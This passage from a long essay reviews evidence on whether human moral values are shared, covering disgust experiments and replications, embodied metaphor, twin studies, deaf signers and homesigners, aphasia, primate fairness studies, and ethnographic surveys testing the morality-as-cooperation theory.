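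Congenital insensitivity to pain is the closest thing to a test of whether lacking a bodily experience removes a shared value, and on the whole the value seems to survive. Bodily experience still matters, because people who lack it misjudge how painful some injuries are, and someone who doesn't realize that an act hurts has less reason to object to it. This is a factual mistake, though, and Danziger and colleagues asked how much an event would hurt, not whether it would be wrong to cause it.

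The result also leaves open what these people use in place of their own experience of pain. They have spent their lives among others who cry out, grimace and talk about pain. Their normal ratings of the situations described in words could come largely from such talk, as could whatever a language model contains about pain. Their response to faces could be innate, or they could have learned what a grimace means. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to study such people as infants, before anyone had explained pain to them.

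### Disgust and condemnation

Disgust makes people avoid rotten food, faeces and other sources of infection, and its triggers overlap a good deal between societies. People also call swindlers disgusting. Several psychologists concluded in the 2000s that bodily disgust contributes to moral judgment. If so, a common reaction to filth might produce common moral rules.

In a 2005 experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word such as "often". Participants judged wrongdoing more harshly if the description contained their word. Some even found fault with a student who merely chose topics for discussion. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that a dirty room or a bad smell could also make judgments harsher, especially in people who pay close attention to their bodies. In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik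 and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink, and those who had the bitter drink judged most harshly.

Landy and Goodwin found a much smaller effect in a later paper, *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), which pooled 50 published and unpublished studies. On average, disgust raised the severity of judgments by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person who was not disgusted about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if disgust had no effect. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect disappeared (-0.01). They regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

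Large new experiments are consistent with the corrected figure. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* tested 1,412 people in two samples and found no direct effect, nor any sign that people more aware of their bodies respond more strongly. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues coordinated a repeat of the drinks experiment in 11 samples totalling 1,137 people and found no reliable effect, with some estimates in the opposite direction.

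*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a newer meta-analysis, however, supports the idea that disgust can intensify moral judgments. But as with the infant studies, a large coordinated experiment is better evidence than an average of many small ones, at least about bitter drinks, which were one of the stronger cases.

Any effect of disgust on moral judgment may also come from general discomfort. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while they judged offences. The ice water produced the harshest judgments. In a second experiment, people with a hand in the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other moral offences. Disgust may therefore have a narrower effect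 that an average over all offences would hide.

Moral offences tend to cause disgust. Using 78 results, Salvo and colleagues estimate the effect at about half a standard deviation. But *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* found that people attribute disgust mainly to events with a risk of infection, including good deeds such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. When the researchers separated immorality from infection risk, its link to disgust largely disappeared.

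People who are easily disgusted do judge somewhat more harshly. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.23 across studies with a total of 72,443 participants. This accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in how severely people judge, and it doesn't show which causes which, or whether a strict upbringing causes both. Smelling something bad for a moment is also very different from being disgusted by something for years, so the failed experiments don't rule out that disgust plays a role as children acquire their values. They do remove the most direct evidence that a common bodily reaction leads people to the same verdicts.

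### Moral language drawn from the body

People describe morality in bodily terms even when nothing disgusts them, as in upright citizens, low tricks, dirty money and clean hands. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue, most fully in *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), that such phrases reveal how people think. Small children feel better when they are clean, fed, strong and able to stand than when they are dirty, hungry or falling over. In Lakoff and Johnson's view, people build their concepts of goodness from these experiences. Because all humans have them, people in unrelated societies should build similar concepts.

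Phrases like "dirty money" can't establish this alone, since a child could learn them like any other idiom. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes that researchers largely agree that people use disgust words for some moral offences, but still dispute whether disgust is specially connected to rules about purity. Psychologists have therefore looked for effects of the body on judgment that don't depend on hearing such phrases.

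Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported in 2006 that people who copied out a first-person story about a selfish act found cleaning products more desirable. Brian Earp and colleagues repeated this experiment in Britain, the United States and India and found no effect in any country. Schnall and colleagues had reported that washing their hands makes people's moral judgments milder, but David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan found almost no difference with much larger samples.

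Daniel Casasanto found better evidence by comparing right-handed and left-handed people. English associates the right side with good, in phrases such as "my right-hand man", and left-handers learn the same phrases. But when he asked people to put a good animal on one side of a cartoon figure and a bad animal on the other, right-handers tended to put the good one on the right and left-handers on the left. He and Evangelia Chrysikou then had right-handers arrange dominoes for about twelve minutes while wearing a bulky glove on their right hand. Afterwards, the right-handers tended to put the good animal on the left.

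The association between goodness and one side evidently comes from which hand a person uses more easily, and language does not override it. This supports Lakoff and Johnson's account of how an abstract idea of goodness can acquire a bodily association. It gives little support to their larger claim, because people don't use left and right to decide whether theft is wrong, and left-handed and right-handed people don't seem to disagree about it.

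### What twin studies measure

Researchers estimate genetic influence by comparing identical twins, who share almost all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, greater similarity between identical twins suggests that genes contribute to the differences between people. *Born to Fear the Machine?* uses this method to study hostility towards AI agents.

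Suppose identical twins' scores on a test of sensitivity to injustice correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.3. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 40 per cent. Estimated by the same method, another 10 per cent of the variation comes from surroundings that twins share, such as their parents' income, and the remaining 50 per cent comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

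Real results are often close to these invented ones. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled* notes that genes typically account for 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in psychological traits, and shared surroundings for less than 15 per cent. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reviews studies that found substantial heritability for altruism, trust in others and political attitudes. The heritability of altruism tends to increase with age.

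For arithmetic reasons, such figures cannot be evidence that people share values because they share genes. If people in two societies rate how wrong certain acts are on a scale from 0 to 10, the variance measures how far their ratings spread around the average.

| Act and society | Average rating | Variance | Variance that goes with genes | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a child for fun, both societies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0, undefined |
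| Lying to a stranger, lenient society | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Lying to a stranger, strict society | 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |

A twin study can't show whether the rule against torture is innate or learned, because people's ratings of torture don't vary. Heritability measures how much of the variation within a society is due to genetic differences, and it ignores the average. Two societies can therefore disagree about lying even if the heritability of their ratings is 40 per cent in both. If the more lenient society adopted the stricter view and everyone's rating rose by three points, the heritability would stay the same, although culture caused the whole change.

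A heritable attitude need not be innate. No one inherits an opinion about a political party, but genes might make one person more anxious or sociable than another, which could influence how each votes. If anything, twin studies help explain disagreement, since they suggest that people who grow up in the same country, speaking the same language, differ in their values partly because their genes differ.

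The small share of variation in values attributed to twins' common surroundings reflects only differences between families in the population studied, so it doesn't show that upbringing has little effect on values. Nearly all the twins in a national study speak the same language, go to similar schools and hear adults condemn theft. A twin study cannot detect what these experiences contribute to everyone's values, because it measures only differences between people.

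## People with little language, and other animals

Researchers can learn what language contributes to people's values by studying people who have little or no language. Some deaf people grow up without a language or acquire one late, and some adults lose theirs through a stroke. They still have human bodies and live among other people. If they judge acts as others do, the agreement doesn't depend on being able to put values into words.

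Most researchers who study people with little language have looked at whether they understand other people's minds, rather than asking them about right and wrong. Many moral judgments depend on that understanding. A woman who walks off with a stranger's suitcase is stealing if she knows it isn't hers, but has only made a mistake if she thinks it is. An observer who can't tell these cases apart may condemn her for the mistake, even if he agrees with everyone else that theft is wrong.

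### The false-belief task

Psychologists usually test this understanding with the false-belief task. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves it somewhere else. The researcher asks where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who understands that Sally is mistaken will name the first place, while a younger child usually names where the marble really is. To check that the child has followed the story, the researcher also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start. Most children pass by age 4 or 5.

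Language could help a child pass a false-belief test by letting her follow the story and the question, but it may also help her think about beliefs. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, point out that "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, whereas a picture of her baking can't by itself convey that the scene is false. They tested 258 children aged three to five over several months, and the children's understanding of such sentences was the strongest direct predictor of their false-belief scores at the end. But Cantonese barely marks such sentences, and children who speak it don't seem to need to master them before they can pass. This piece of grammar may therefore help in some languages without being essential.

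### Deaf children who learn to sign late

At least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, so these children may have little access to any language for years. Deaf children with deaf parents usually learn to sign from birth. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effects of late language from those of deafness.

Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, studied 33 children aged 4 to 12, all fluent in American Sign Language by the time of the test. Twenty-one had been exposed to it from birth, and the other 12 were first exposed between three months and seven years of age. In one task, an experimenter signed a story and asked the children about the characters' thoughts and conduct. In the other, she laid out pictures that ended with one character harming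 another, by accident or on purpose, and the child answered with a thumb up, down or sideways. The table gives the average proportion of moral questions each group answered correctly.

| Task | Signed from birth | Learned to sign late |
|---|---|---|
| Signed story | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Pictures | 0.73 | 0.74 |

People who learned late scored lower on questions asked in language but not on questions asked in pictures. This interaction was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046), and the researchers had sorted the questions into moral and other kinds after the fact.

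Late signers did about as well with stories as with pictures, while the children who had signed from birth did much better with stories. Early language may therefore have taught children to use a story to work out what somebody meant to do. This would fit Heyes's prediction that children who hear little commentary from adults will find explicit reasoning about rules harder. It is a little different from concluding that the late signers held the same moral views and merely had trouble with stories. Richardson and colleagues also doubt that language hid what the late signers understood, since all the children did better on false-belief questions in signed stories than in pictures. They suggest that the signed task was more sensitive partly because it included harder ideas, such as lies and sarcasm. But that doesn't explain the gap on moral questions, which were part of both tasks.

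The equal scores for pictures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the late signers were about a year older on average and older children do better. When the researchers adjusted for age, children who had learned to sign later tended to do slightly worse with pictures too, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The two tasks also used different questions, and five of the children who had signed from birth took only the picture task.

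A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that a child has different values. A child who gives a thumbs down to someone who accidentally hurts a friend may agree with adults that the injury is bad, but not excuse the person who caused it. Adults in different societies also give intentions different weight, so the "correct" answer partly reflects local norms.

Other experiments have found larger delays in understanding beliefs. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews a study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal in which late-signing deaf children, who were nine on average, averaged 1.44 passes on three false-belief tasks. Deaf children who had signed from birth averaged 2.73, and hearing children of four and a half averaged 2.52. Teachers rated the two deaf groups' language skills about equally, so the late signers' current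 fluency doesn't explain their low scores.

To understand other minds, children may need years of conversation outside the home as well as early language. Several findings in the same review are hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that early language gives children this understanding. In Estonia, deaf children who had signed with their parents from birth scored 6.59 out of 8 on a set of tests if their schools used sign language, but only 4.46 if their schools taught through speech and lipreading. Despite their early language, the second group did no better than late signers.

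Deaf children's difficulty with false-belief tests does not come only from trouble understanding the questions. Ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers, all about two years old, watched a silent cartoon in which a mouse changed its hiding place while a cat was away. When the cat returned, all ten hearing toddlers looked first at the place where the cat should have expected the mouse to be, and none of the deaf toddlers did. It is surprising that language would matter so much at an age when hearing children have had few conversations about beliefs, and other laboratories have had trouble reproducing experiments that infer an understanding of beliefs from where infants look. In a later study, eight children with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, performed above chance on spoken false-belief questions but only at chance on the silent cartoon. If words were the main obstacle,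 the children should have found the silent cartoon easier.

Peterson and Henry Wellman found that some deaf children who failed the standard task could still explain why a mistaken person had acted as he did. Meristo and Surian add that deaf children may communicate well and form good relationships despite failing the task. They also suggest that the cause of some children's deafness may have affected their brains in other ways. One study of children born blind found delays in understanding minds only in those whose blindness had a neural cause, but nobody has made the same comparison among deaf children.

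### Nicaraguan signers and homesigners

In the late 1970s, a school in Managua, Nicaragua, brought together deaf children who had no common language. They began to create one, and the younger children who arrived later learned it from them and made it richer. The first group therefore had more life experience than the second but a less developed language.

In 2001, Pyers and Senghas tested eight people from the first group and ten from the second (*Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, 2009). The task, described in Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency*, required few words. Participants saw pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves it. They completed the story by choosing a picture of the returning boy looking in either the old place or the new one. They also described videos so the researchers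 could count their signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

Only participants who used verbs of this kind passed, and all of them belonged to the younger group (Tager-Flusberg, 2011, *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*). By 2003, many of the older signers had learned such signs from the younger ones, and they passed too. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* concludes that learning language drives the development of a mature theory of mind, over and above social experience. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison of two groups would be, because the same people changed. But the older signers probably learned the new signs by talking more with younger people, and those conversations could have taught them about beliefs even if the vocabulary made no difference.

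Tager-Flusberg accepts that language had a causal role here but distinguishes passing the task from having a theory of mind. She expects that the older signers already had some implicit understanding of other people's beliefs, which researchers could look for by tracking the signers' eye movements.

Some deaf Nicaraguans never join this community. They communicate with hearing relatives through gestures they invented themselves, called homesign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35. All four could tell what someone sitting opposite them saw. They also passed a "false photograph" test, in which the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck and swapped the duck for a truck before anyone saw the print. The homesigners knew the print would show the duck.

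The homesigners failed when they had to consider a person's mistaken belief instead of an outdated photograph. Each chose from three plates, holding one, two and four biscuits, took the plate of four, and discovered that those biscuits were fake. Then a newcomer came in, and the participant could win money by predicting which plate he would choose. All four homesigners predicted that he would choose the two real biscuits, although they had just chosen the fake ones themselves. They also failed a similar test with a matchbox that held a key.

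But four of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling also failed the biscuit test, despite having heard Spanish since birth. If each homesigner had the same 50% chance of passing, all four would fail one time in 16, which is not rare enough to rule out lack of schooling as the explanation. Five of the study's six first-group signers had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier and had not improved, so the gains that Pyers and Senghas saw may not extend to every false-belief task.

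Homesigners are the closest real counterpart to the deaf adult without language who might object at the roadside market. Gagne and Coppola describe the four homesigners they studied as sociable with familiar people and strangers. Their experiments tested what the homesigners thought other people saw or believed, but not whether they thought it wrong to take a child's food. Researchers could test that fairly easily by showing them pictures and asking for a thumbs up or down.

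### Missing conversation, schooling and company

Children who lack a language usually lack other things too, such as schooling. Cheng, Roth and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Early Language Deprivation on Brain Connectivity*, studied the brains of three deaf people whose first real exposure to a language came at about 13, 14 and 21. One had received no schooling in the country where he was born. Another's guardians had kept her at home until she was 12, and she then had only 16 months of schooling in total before she began to learn a sign language. The third had not gone to school before he was 21. If any of them had held unusual moral views, the cause could have been a lack of vocabulary, a lack of explanations from adults, or too few playmates to quarrel and make up with.

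These confounds weaken evidence of difference much more than evidence of agreement. If people like these condemned the same acts as their neighbours, they would have come to agree without words, lessons or much ordinary company. They could still have learned from facial expressions and punishments, but not from spoken rules.

Researchers can avoid some of the confounds by giving children new experience. In a study that Meristo and Surian review, deaf children spent six weeks learning about beliefs through pictures with thought bubbles. Their average false-belief score rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while comparison groups improved little or not at all. The children's families and schools stayed the same, so the training probably caused the gain. However, the training combined pictures with talk, and nobody measured whether the children became more willing to excuse accidents.

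### Adults who lose language

A stroke or infection can damage the brain areas that process language and leave an adult with aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak or understand. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who had lost most of his grammar and could no longer form sentences. He could still reason about causes and work out what another person would wrongly expect to find in a container. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson draw on such patients in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), and add that the brain regions that process sentences respond little when healthy people do arithmetic or think about other minds.

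This is strong evidence that adults can think about someone's beliefs without putting the thought into a sentence. It seems to conflict with the Nicaraguan results only if language plays the same role throughout life. Language may help children develop an understanding of beliefs that they can then use without it as adults.

People with aphasia grew up hearing rules, gossip and praise, and they acquired their values before they lost language, so they can't show that values arise without it. They resemble the adults with prefrontal injuries who could still state rules they had learned long before. The tests also concerned beliefs and causes, not right and wrong. Davidson could accept all of this and still hold that nobody acquires beliefs without language.

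### Consolation, helping and unequal pay in other primates

Other primates have never had a human language, so whatever they share with humans cannot depend on one. When humans and chimpanzees behave alike, the most likely reason is often that their common ancestor behaved that way too. But young chimpanzees also depend on their mothers for years, play with others and feel pain, so similar behavior is little help in distinguishing inherited values from embodied or developmental ones. Animals can also behave as a moral person would without judging that others ought to do the same.

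Consolation is the best-supported resemblance between humans and other animals. In the 1970s, Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen observed that after a fight between chimpanzees, a bystander would sometimes approach the victim and embrace or kiss it. Later observers have seen this in several groups of apes. It suggests that a readiness to respond to another's distress is older than language, as Hume would have expected. However, an ape might approach a victim partly to calm itself or to avoid being attacked next.

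Experiments on helping have given more mixed results. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that young chimpanzees, like human toddlers, would hand a person an object he was reaching for. The next year, Warneken and colleagues found that chimpanzees would release a peg so that another could get through a door to food. In 2016, Claudio Tennie and colleagues ran a similar experiment but added a version in which the same action kept food away from the other chimpanzee. The animals performed the action about as readily whether it helped or hindered, so some apparent helping may come from an interest in the apparatus. Joan Silk and colleagues had found in 2005 that chimpanzees who could deliver food to a companion without losing any food themselves chose that option no more often than when no companion was there. Children in six societies who were given a similar choice gave more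 often as they grew older.

In the most famous experiment, which Sarah Brosnan and de Waal reported in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), capuchin monkeys normally exchanged a token for a piece of cucumber. When a monkey saw its neighbour get a grape for a token, it often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber. It refused even more often if the neighbour got the grape for nothing. Brosnan and de Waal took this as support for the view that aversion to inequity evolved early.

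The monkeys might have refused because they had seen a grape and hoped for one, regardless of who was eating it. Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested a related explanation with chimpanzees in 2017. The chimpanzees refused poorer food more often when a person gave it to them than when a machine did, but it made no difference whether a partner was there getting better food. They seemed disappointed in the person rather than envious of the partner. In 2024, Oded Ritov and colleagues reanalysed data from 23 studies of 18 species and found no evidence that animals refuse food because others get more. Their analysis covers only experiments in which an animal accepts or rejects what it is offered. The capuchin experiment was one of these, so it is now weak evidence for an inherited sense of fairness.

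Even a clear result would have matched only part of human fairness. A monkey that rejects cucumber is objecting to getting the worse reward itself, whereas children in some societies also come to refuse a larger share than their partner's.

People object when a stranger is wronged, but apes do little that resembles this. Katrin Riedl and colleagues found in 2012 that chimpanzees would punish a thief who took their own food but not one who took another chimpanzee's. In 2018, Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare reported that bonobos preferred characters who hindered others to characters who helped, perhaps because they took hindering as a sign of dominance. Language shouldn't be credited with the whole difference, because humans also depend on partners for food and raise one another's children, and either of these could have given them a reason to care how strangers behave.

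## What ethnographies record about shared moral rules

Anthropologists have described the moral rules of hundreds of societies, far more than experimenters have visited. From these written accounts, called ethnographies, researchers can count how many societies approve of a particular rule and check whether any condemn it. But all of these societies have language, so the accounts can't show what people would value without it.

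### Anthropologists on moral diversity

The dispute over whether all societies share moral rules is older than anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, quote John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that whole societies had slighted or condemned almost every moral principle. Hume disagreed. In 1906 Edvard Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, published a large survey of customs, laws and religions. As Curry and colleagues summarise it, he thought that evolved moral emotions lead people everywhere to forbid killing and theft and to approve of generosity, mutual aid and honesty. He attributed differences to outside circumstances, beliefs about the supernatural and how widely people extend their concern. The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict argued in 1934 that "morality" is just a convenient name for the habits a society approves of. One of her examples was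 a Kwakiutl chief on the Pacific coast of Canada whose sister and niece had died on a journey. His people treated any death in the family as an insult, so he led a party that killed nine sleeping strangers, and they felt better afterwards. Donald Brown's 1991 list of human universals was closer to Westermarck's view. It included reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. But Curry and colleagues point out that Brown's book contains no data, and they treat its claims as hypotheses that need evidence.

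### Seven problems of cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation begins with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. In a non-zero-sum game, both players can gain, but they may first have to solve a problem, such as how to stop one of them from cheating. *Morality as Cooperation* describes morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to such problems. The last column of the table gives the percentage of 60 societies in which Curry and colleagues later found each rule.

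| Rule | Problem behind it | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Help your family | Relatives share genes, so natural selection can favour helping them even at a cost | 78% |
| Help your group | People gain by acting together, but only if they settle on the same plan | 73% |
| Return favours and injuries | Someone can accept help and give none back | 72% |
| Be brave | Rivals can avoid a damaging fight if the stronger one displays his strength | 53% |
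| Respect superiors | The weaker rival has to give way for this to work | 58% |
| Divide disputed things fairly | Several people want something that they could split | 15% |
| Respect property | Several people want something that one of them already has | 90% |

The property rule illustrates the reasoning. Suppose two people want a fruit worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10. If they are equally strong and always fight, each averages −3 (half of 4 plus half of −10). Now suppose whoever arrives first keeps the fruit and will defend it, while the other gives way. If each arrives first half the time, each averages 2. Someone who always fights instead gets 4 when he arrives first and averages −3 when he arrives second. His overall average is 0.5, so he would do better to follow the rule too.

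If the theory is right, people will call all seven kinds of behaviour good wherever these problems arise. They should disapprove of one only when it hinders larger-scale cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.

### Reading about 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested this with the Human Relations Area Files, an archive whose staff index ethnographies paragraph by paragraph. They used an existing sample of 60 societies from six regions. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in the society for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language.

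The researchers collected paragraphs that the archive labels "Ethics" or "Norms" and searched the rest for moral keywords, which gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their differences by discussion. This produced 962 observations, and the behaviour was considered good in 961. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs reported that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property.

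The figure of 961 out of 962 exaggerates the evidence, because coders could record approval when an ethnographer merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" in passing. The lack of societies that condemn these behaviours is stronger evidence, since an anthropologist who had found a people that despised bravery, or thought it wrong to help a brother, would have had every reason to write about it.

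The readers' initial agreement was moderate overall, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but it was only 0.14 for fairness. The third reader had counted praise for sharing in general, while the other two counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. The team adopted the narrower definition, under which fairness appeared in only 17 paragraphs, from nine societies. The low figure of 15 per cent therefore depends heavily on the definition and is weak evidence of how many peoples dislike unfair treatment.

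### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey with a program that counts words. They made 14 word lists, two for each of the seven rules, with one for keeping the rule and one for breaking it. They and five colleagues who knew the theory first came up with about 500 words and phrases, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity. They then added related words from WordNet, a large database of English, and removed irrelevant ones by hand, such as synonyms for "member" in the sense of "penis".

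The program processed 9,653 paragraphs labelled "Ethics", about 1.6 million words on 256 societies, including most or all of the original 60. For each paragraph, it calculated the percentage of words that were on each list.

To validate the lists, Alfano and colleagues used the word counts to predict the earlier readers' decisions on 2,436 paragraphs. The predictions were right about 80 per cent of the time. Readers had found family values in only 138 of the paragraphs, so always answering "no" for family would have been right 94 per cent of the time. The model identified 110 of the 138 but also flagged 469 paragraphs in which readers had seen no family values. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its scores ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

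The same errors inflate the results for whole societies. The model found fairness in 58 per cent of the original 60 societies, while readers found it in 15 per cent. Alfano and colleagues reason that the model probably overestimates by about as much in the 196 new societies, so the true percentages there should be close to those in the first sample. But the model found every rule in a smaller share of the new societies, with gaps ranging from 7 percentage points for group loyalty to 19 for reciprocity. This may be because some of the new societies have fewer useful paragraphs. The larger study makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual, but it can't confirm that people approve of the rules. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a word count gives the same score to "helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad".

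The regions differed somewhat. Words for heroism made up 0.91 per cent of the text on Europe and 0.27 per cent of that on North America, while words for deference ranged from 0.38 per cent in Oceania to 0.13 per cent in South America. But paragraphs varied so much within each region that region accounted for at most about 6 per cent of the variation in any rule's scores. These modest differences may partly reflect which communities anthropologists chose to visit. The European examples that Alfano and colleagues quote include Greek shepherds and Montenegrin clans with blood feuds, and neither is typical of Europe.

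### Gaps, translations and borrowed rules

A society may hold a rule that its ethnographers never wrote down. Curry and colleagues found only one of the seven rules for the Somali and one for the Khasi of India, though both peoples surely value more than that. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the rules, with a correlation of 0.43. This accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between societies, so thin coverage is only part of the explanation. People may also leave a rule unstated because hardly anyone wants to break it. An earlier survey, listed in Curry and colleagues' supplement, found an explicit ban on incest in only 33 of 129 societies.

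Most of the archive is in English, and outsiders wrote most of it. The search terms were also English, apart from a few such as *xiao*, the Chinese word for devotion to one's parents. When an ethnographer writes that the Bemba of Zambia "respect" their elders, the word may cover admiration, good manners or fear of a curse. Some of the agreement in the archive may come from the translation, as with the missionary's dictionary. But ethnographers sometimes record the local term. The Kapauku of New Guinea call their idea of justice *uta-uta*, or "half-half", which the ethnographer thought was close to equity, though even "fair" is hard to translate.

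Two ethnographers can also describe the same people in opposite ways. One reported that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid. Another wrote that they regard help as free and feel no obligation to return it, and that a Navajo man once thanked him by saying that he could do it again some day. Both passages are in the archive, and a reader cannot tell from them which author understood the Navajo better.

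Societies may also share moral rules because they borrowed them from each other. Researchers chose the 60-society sample partly to reduce this problem, known as Galton's problem, but Curry and colleagues accept that it remains. Eleven of the societies belong to the archive's "Circum-Mediterranean" region, which stretches from Lapland to Senegal. All eleven are mostly Muslim or Christian, and both religions teach people to honour their parents and not to steal. Preachers and translators could have spread these rules through talk. Borrowing less plausibly explains similarities between the Ona of Tierra del Fuego and the Aranda of central Australia, whose ancestors lived apart for many thousands of years. But Lutheran missionaries had settled among the Aranda by 1877, before anthropologists published the best-known accounts of them.

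### Which rule comes first, and whom it protects

Societies that approve of the same seven rules can still disagree about what to do when two rules conflict. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a rule was present, but they had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that the duty of revenge outweighed the wish for harmony only in some places. They found 18 passages in which two rules clashed, half of them between family and group. In a published comment on the paper, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while his later follower Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

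The broad categories also hide disagreement. "Reciprocity" included both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so societies that admire revenge and societies that admire forgiveness would both count as approving of it. Yet they would give opposite advice to a man whose brother had been hurt. "Property" covered very different rules about who could own what, including rules in some societies that allowed people to own other people.

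The rules also do not protect everyone. The coding instructions described the property rule as not stealing "from your group at least", so a people that robbed its neighbours could still count as respecting property. Alfano and colleagues quote a report that Bedouin regarded stealing an enemy's cattle as an exploit to be proud of. The Pashtun of northern Pakistan encouraged children to steal from other houses because it showed self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues also quote an ethnographer who wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. They interpret such cases as conflicts between two of the seven values. This interpretation fits the thefts, which people admired for their daring, better than it fits the !Kung, whose ethnographer describes people who seem not to care about bravery in battle.

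### Objections to the theory

The journal published four comments on the 2019 paper. The economist Herbert Gintis welcomed the results. Wong agreed that cooperation is central to morality but argued that morality also offers people ideals of a worthwhile life. The other two comments were more critical.

The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that Curry and colleagues had shown that people moralise cooperation, but not that they moralise only cooperation. People everywhere care what happens to the bodies of the dead. They also condemn a man who has sex with a pig, but not because he is a bad cooperator. Bloom also thought that hitting someone without reason is a more basic wrong than cowardice or theft. He wondered why people regard cooperation as a duty instead of merely liking it, as they like ice cream.

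In reply, Curry and colleagues argued that people judge hitting by its effect on cooperation, since they condemn assault but accept self-defence and some punishments. They suggested that sexual rules often concern cooperation too. Adultery breaks an agreement, for example, and monogamy shares out partners more equally. They answered the point about ice cream by saying that other people impose the demands of cooperation, while someone acting alone can follow his own tastes.

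The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to the Hindu ban on killing cows, which they said had let herds overgraze the land until people and cattle starved. Curry and colleagues replied that people might see a cow as a mother, a symbol of their group, a creature that deserves gratitude or a sign of wealth. Each suggestion is possible, but a theory that offers four explanations for one taboo could probably explain any other. The coding instructions make this even easier, since they counted "adopting local conventions" as a way of helping the group, which means that obeying any local rule is cooperation.

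The seven rules could still be very common even if the theory fails to explain every moral rule. The objections matter more for how much of morality societies agree on. Two societies might agree about family and theft but differ over food, sex and burial, which their members may care about just as much.

Smith and Kurzban also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The one who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings by work done, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both would have said they believed in fairness. Curry and colleagues accept this result because they expect people to prefer whichever form of cooperation benefits them most.

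### Inherited rules or shared problems

Curry's *Morality as Natural History* (2004) built on Hume's idea that moral values come from passions inherent to human nature. The later theory makes a weaker claim about causes. Alfano and colleagues say that it is "indifferent" to whether people cooperate because of innate feelings, inherited customs or deliberately designed institutions. Curry also proposed the motion in a debate published as *Morality is fundamentally an evolved solution to problems of social co-operation* (Gellner, Curry and colleagues, 2020), but "evolved" need not mean innate, because customs can evolve as well as genes. In their reply to Bloom, Curry and colleagues derive predictions about innate mechanisms only after separately assuming that some exist.

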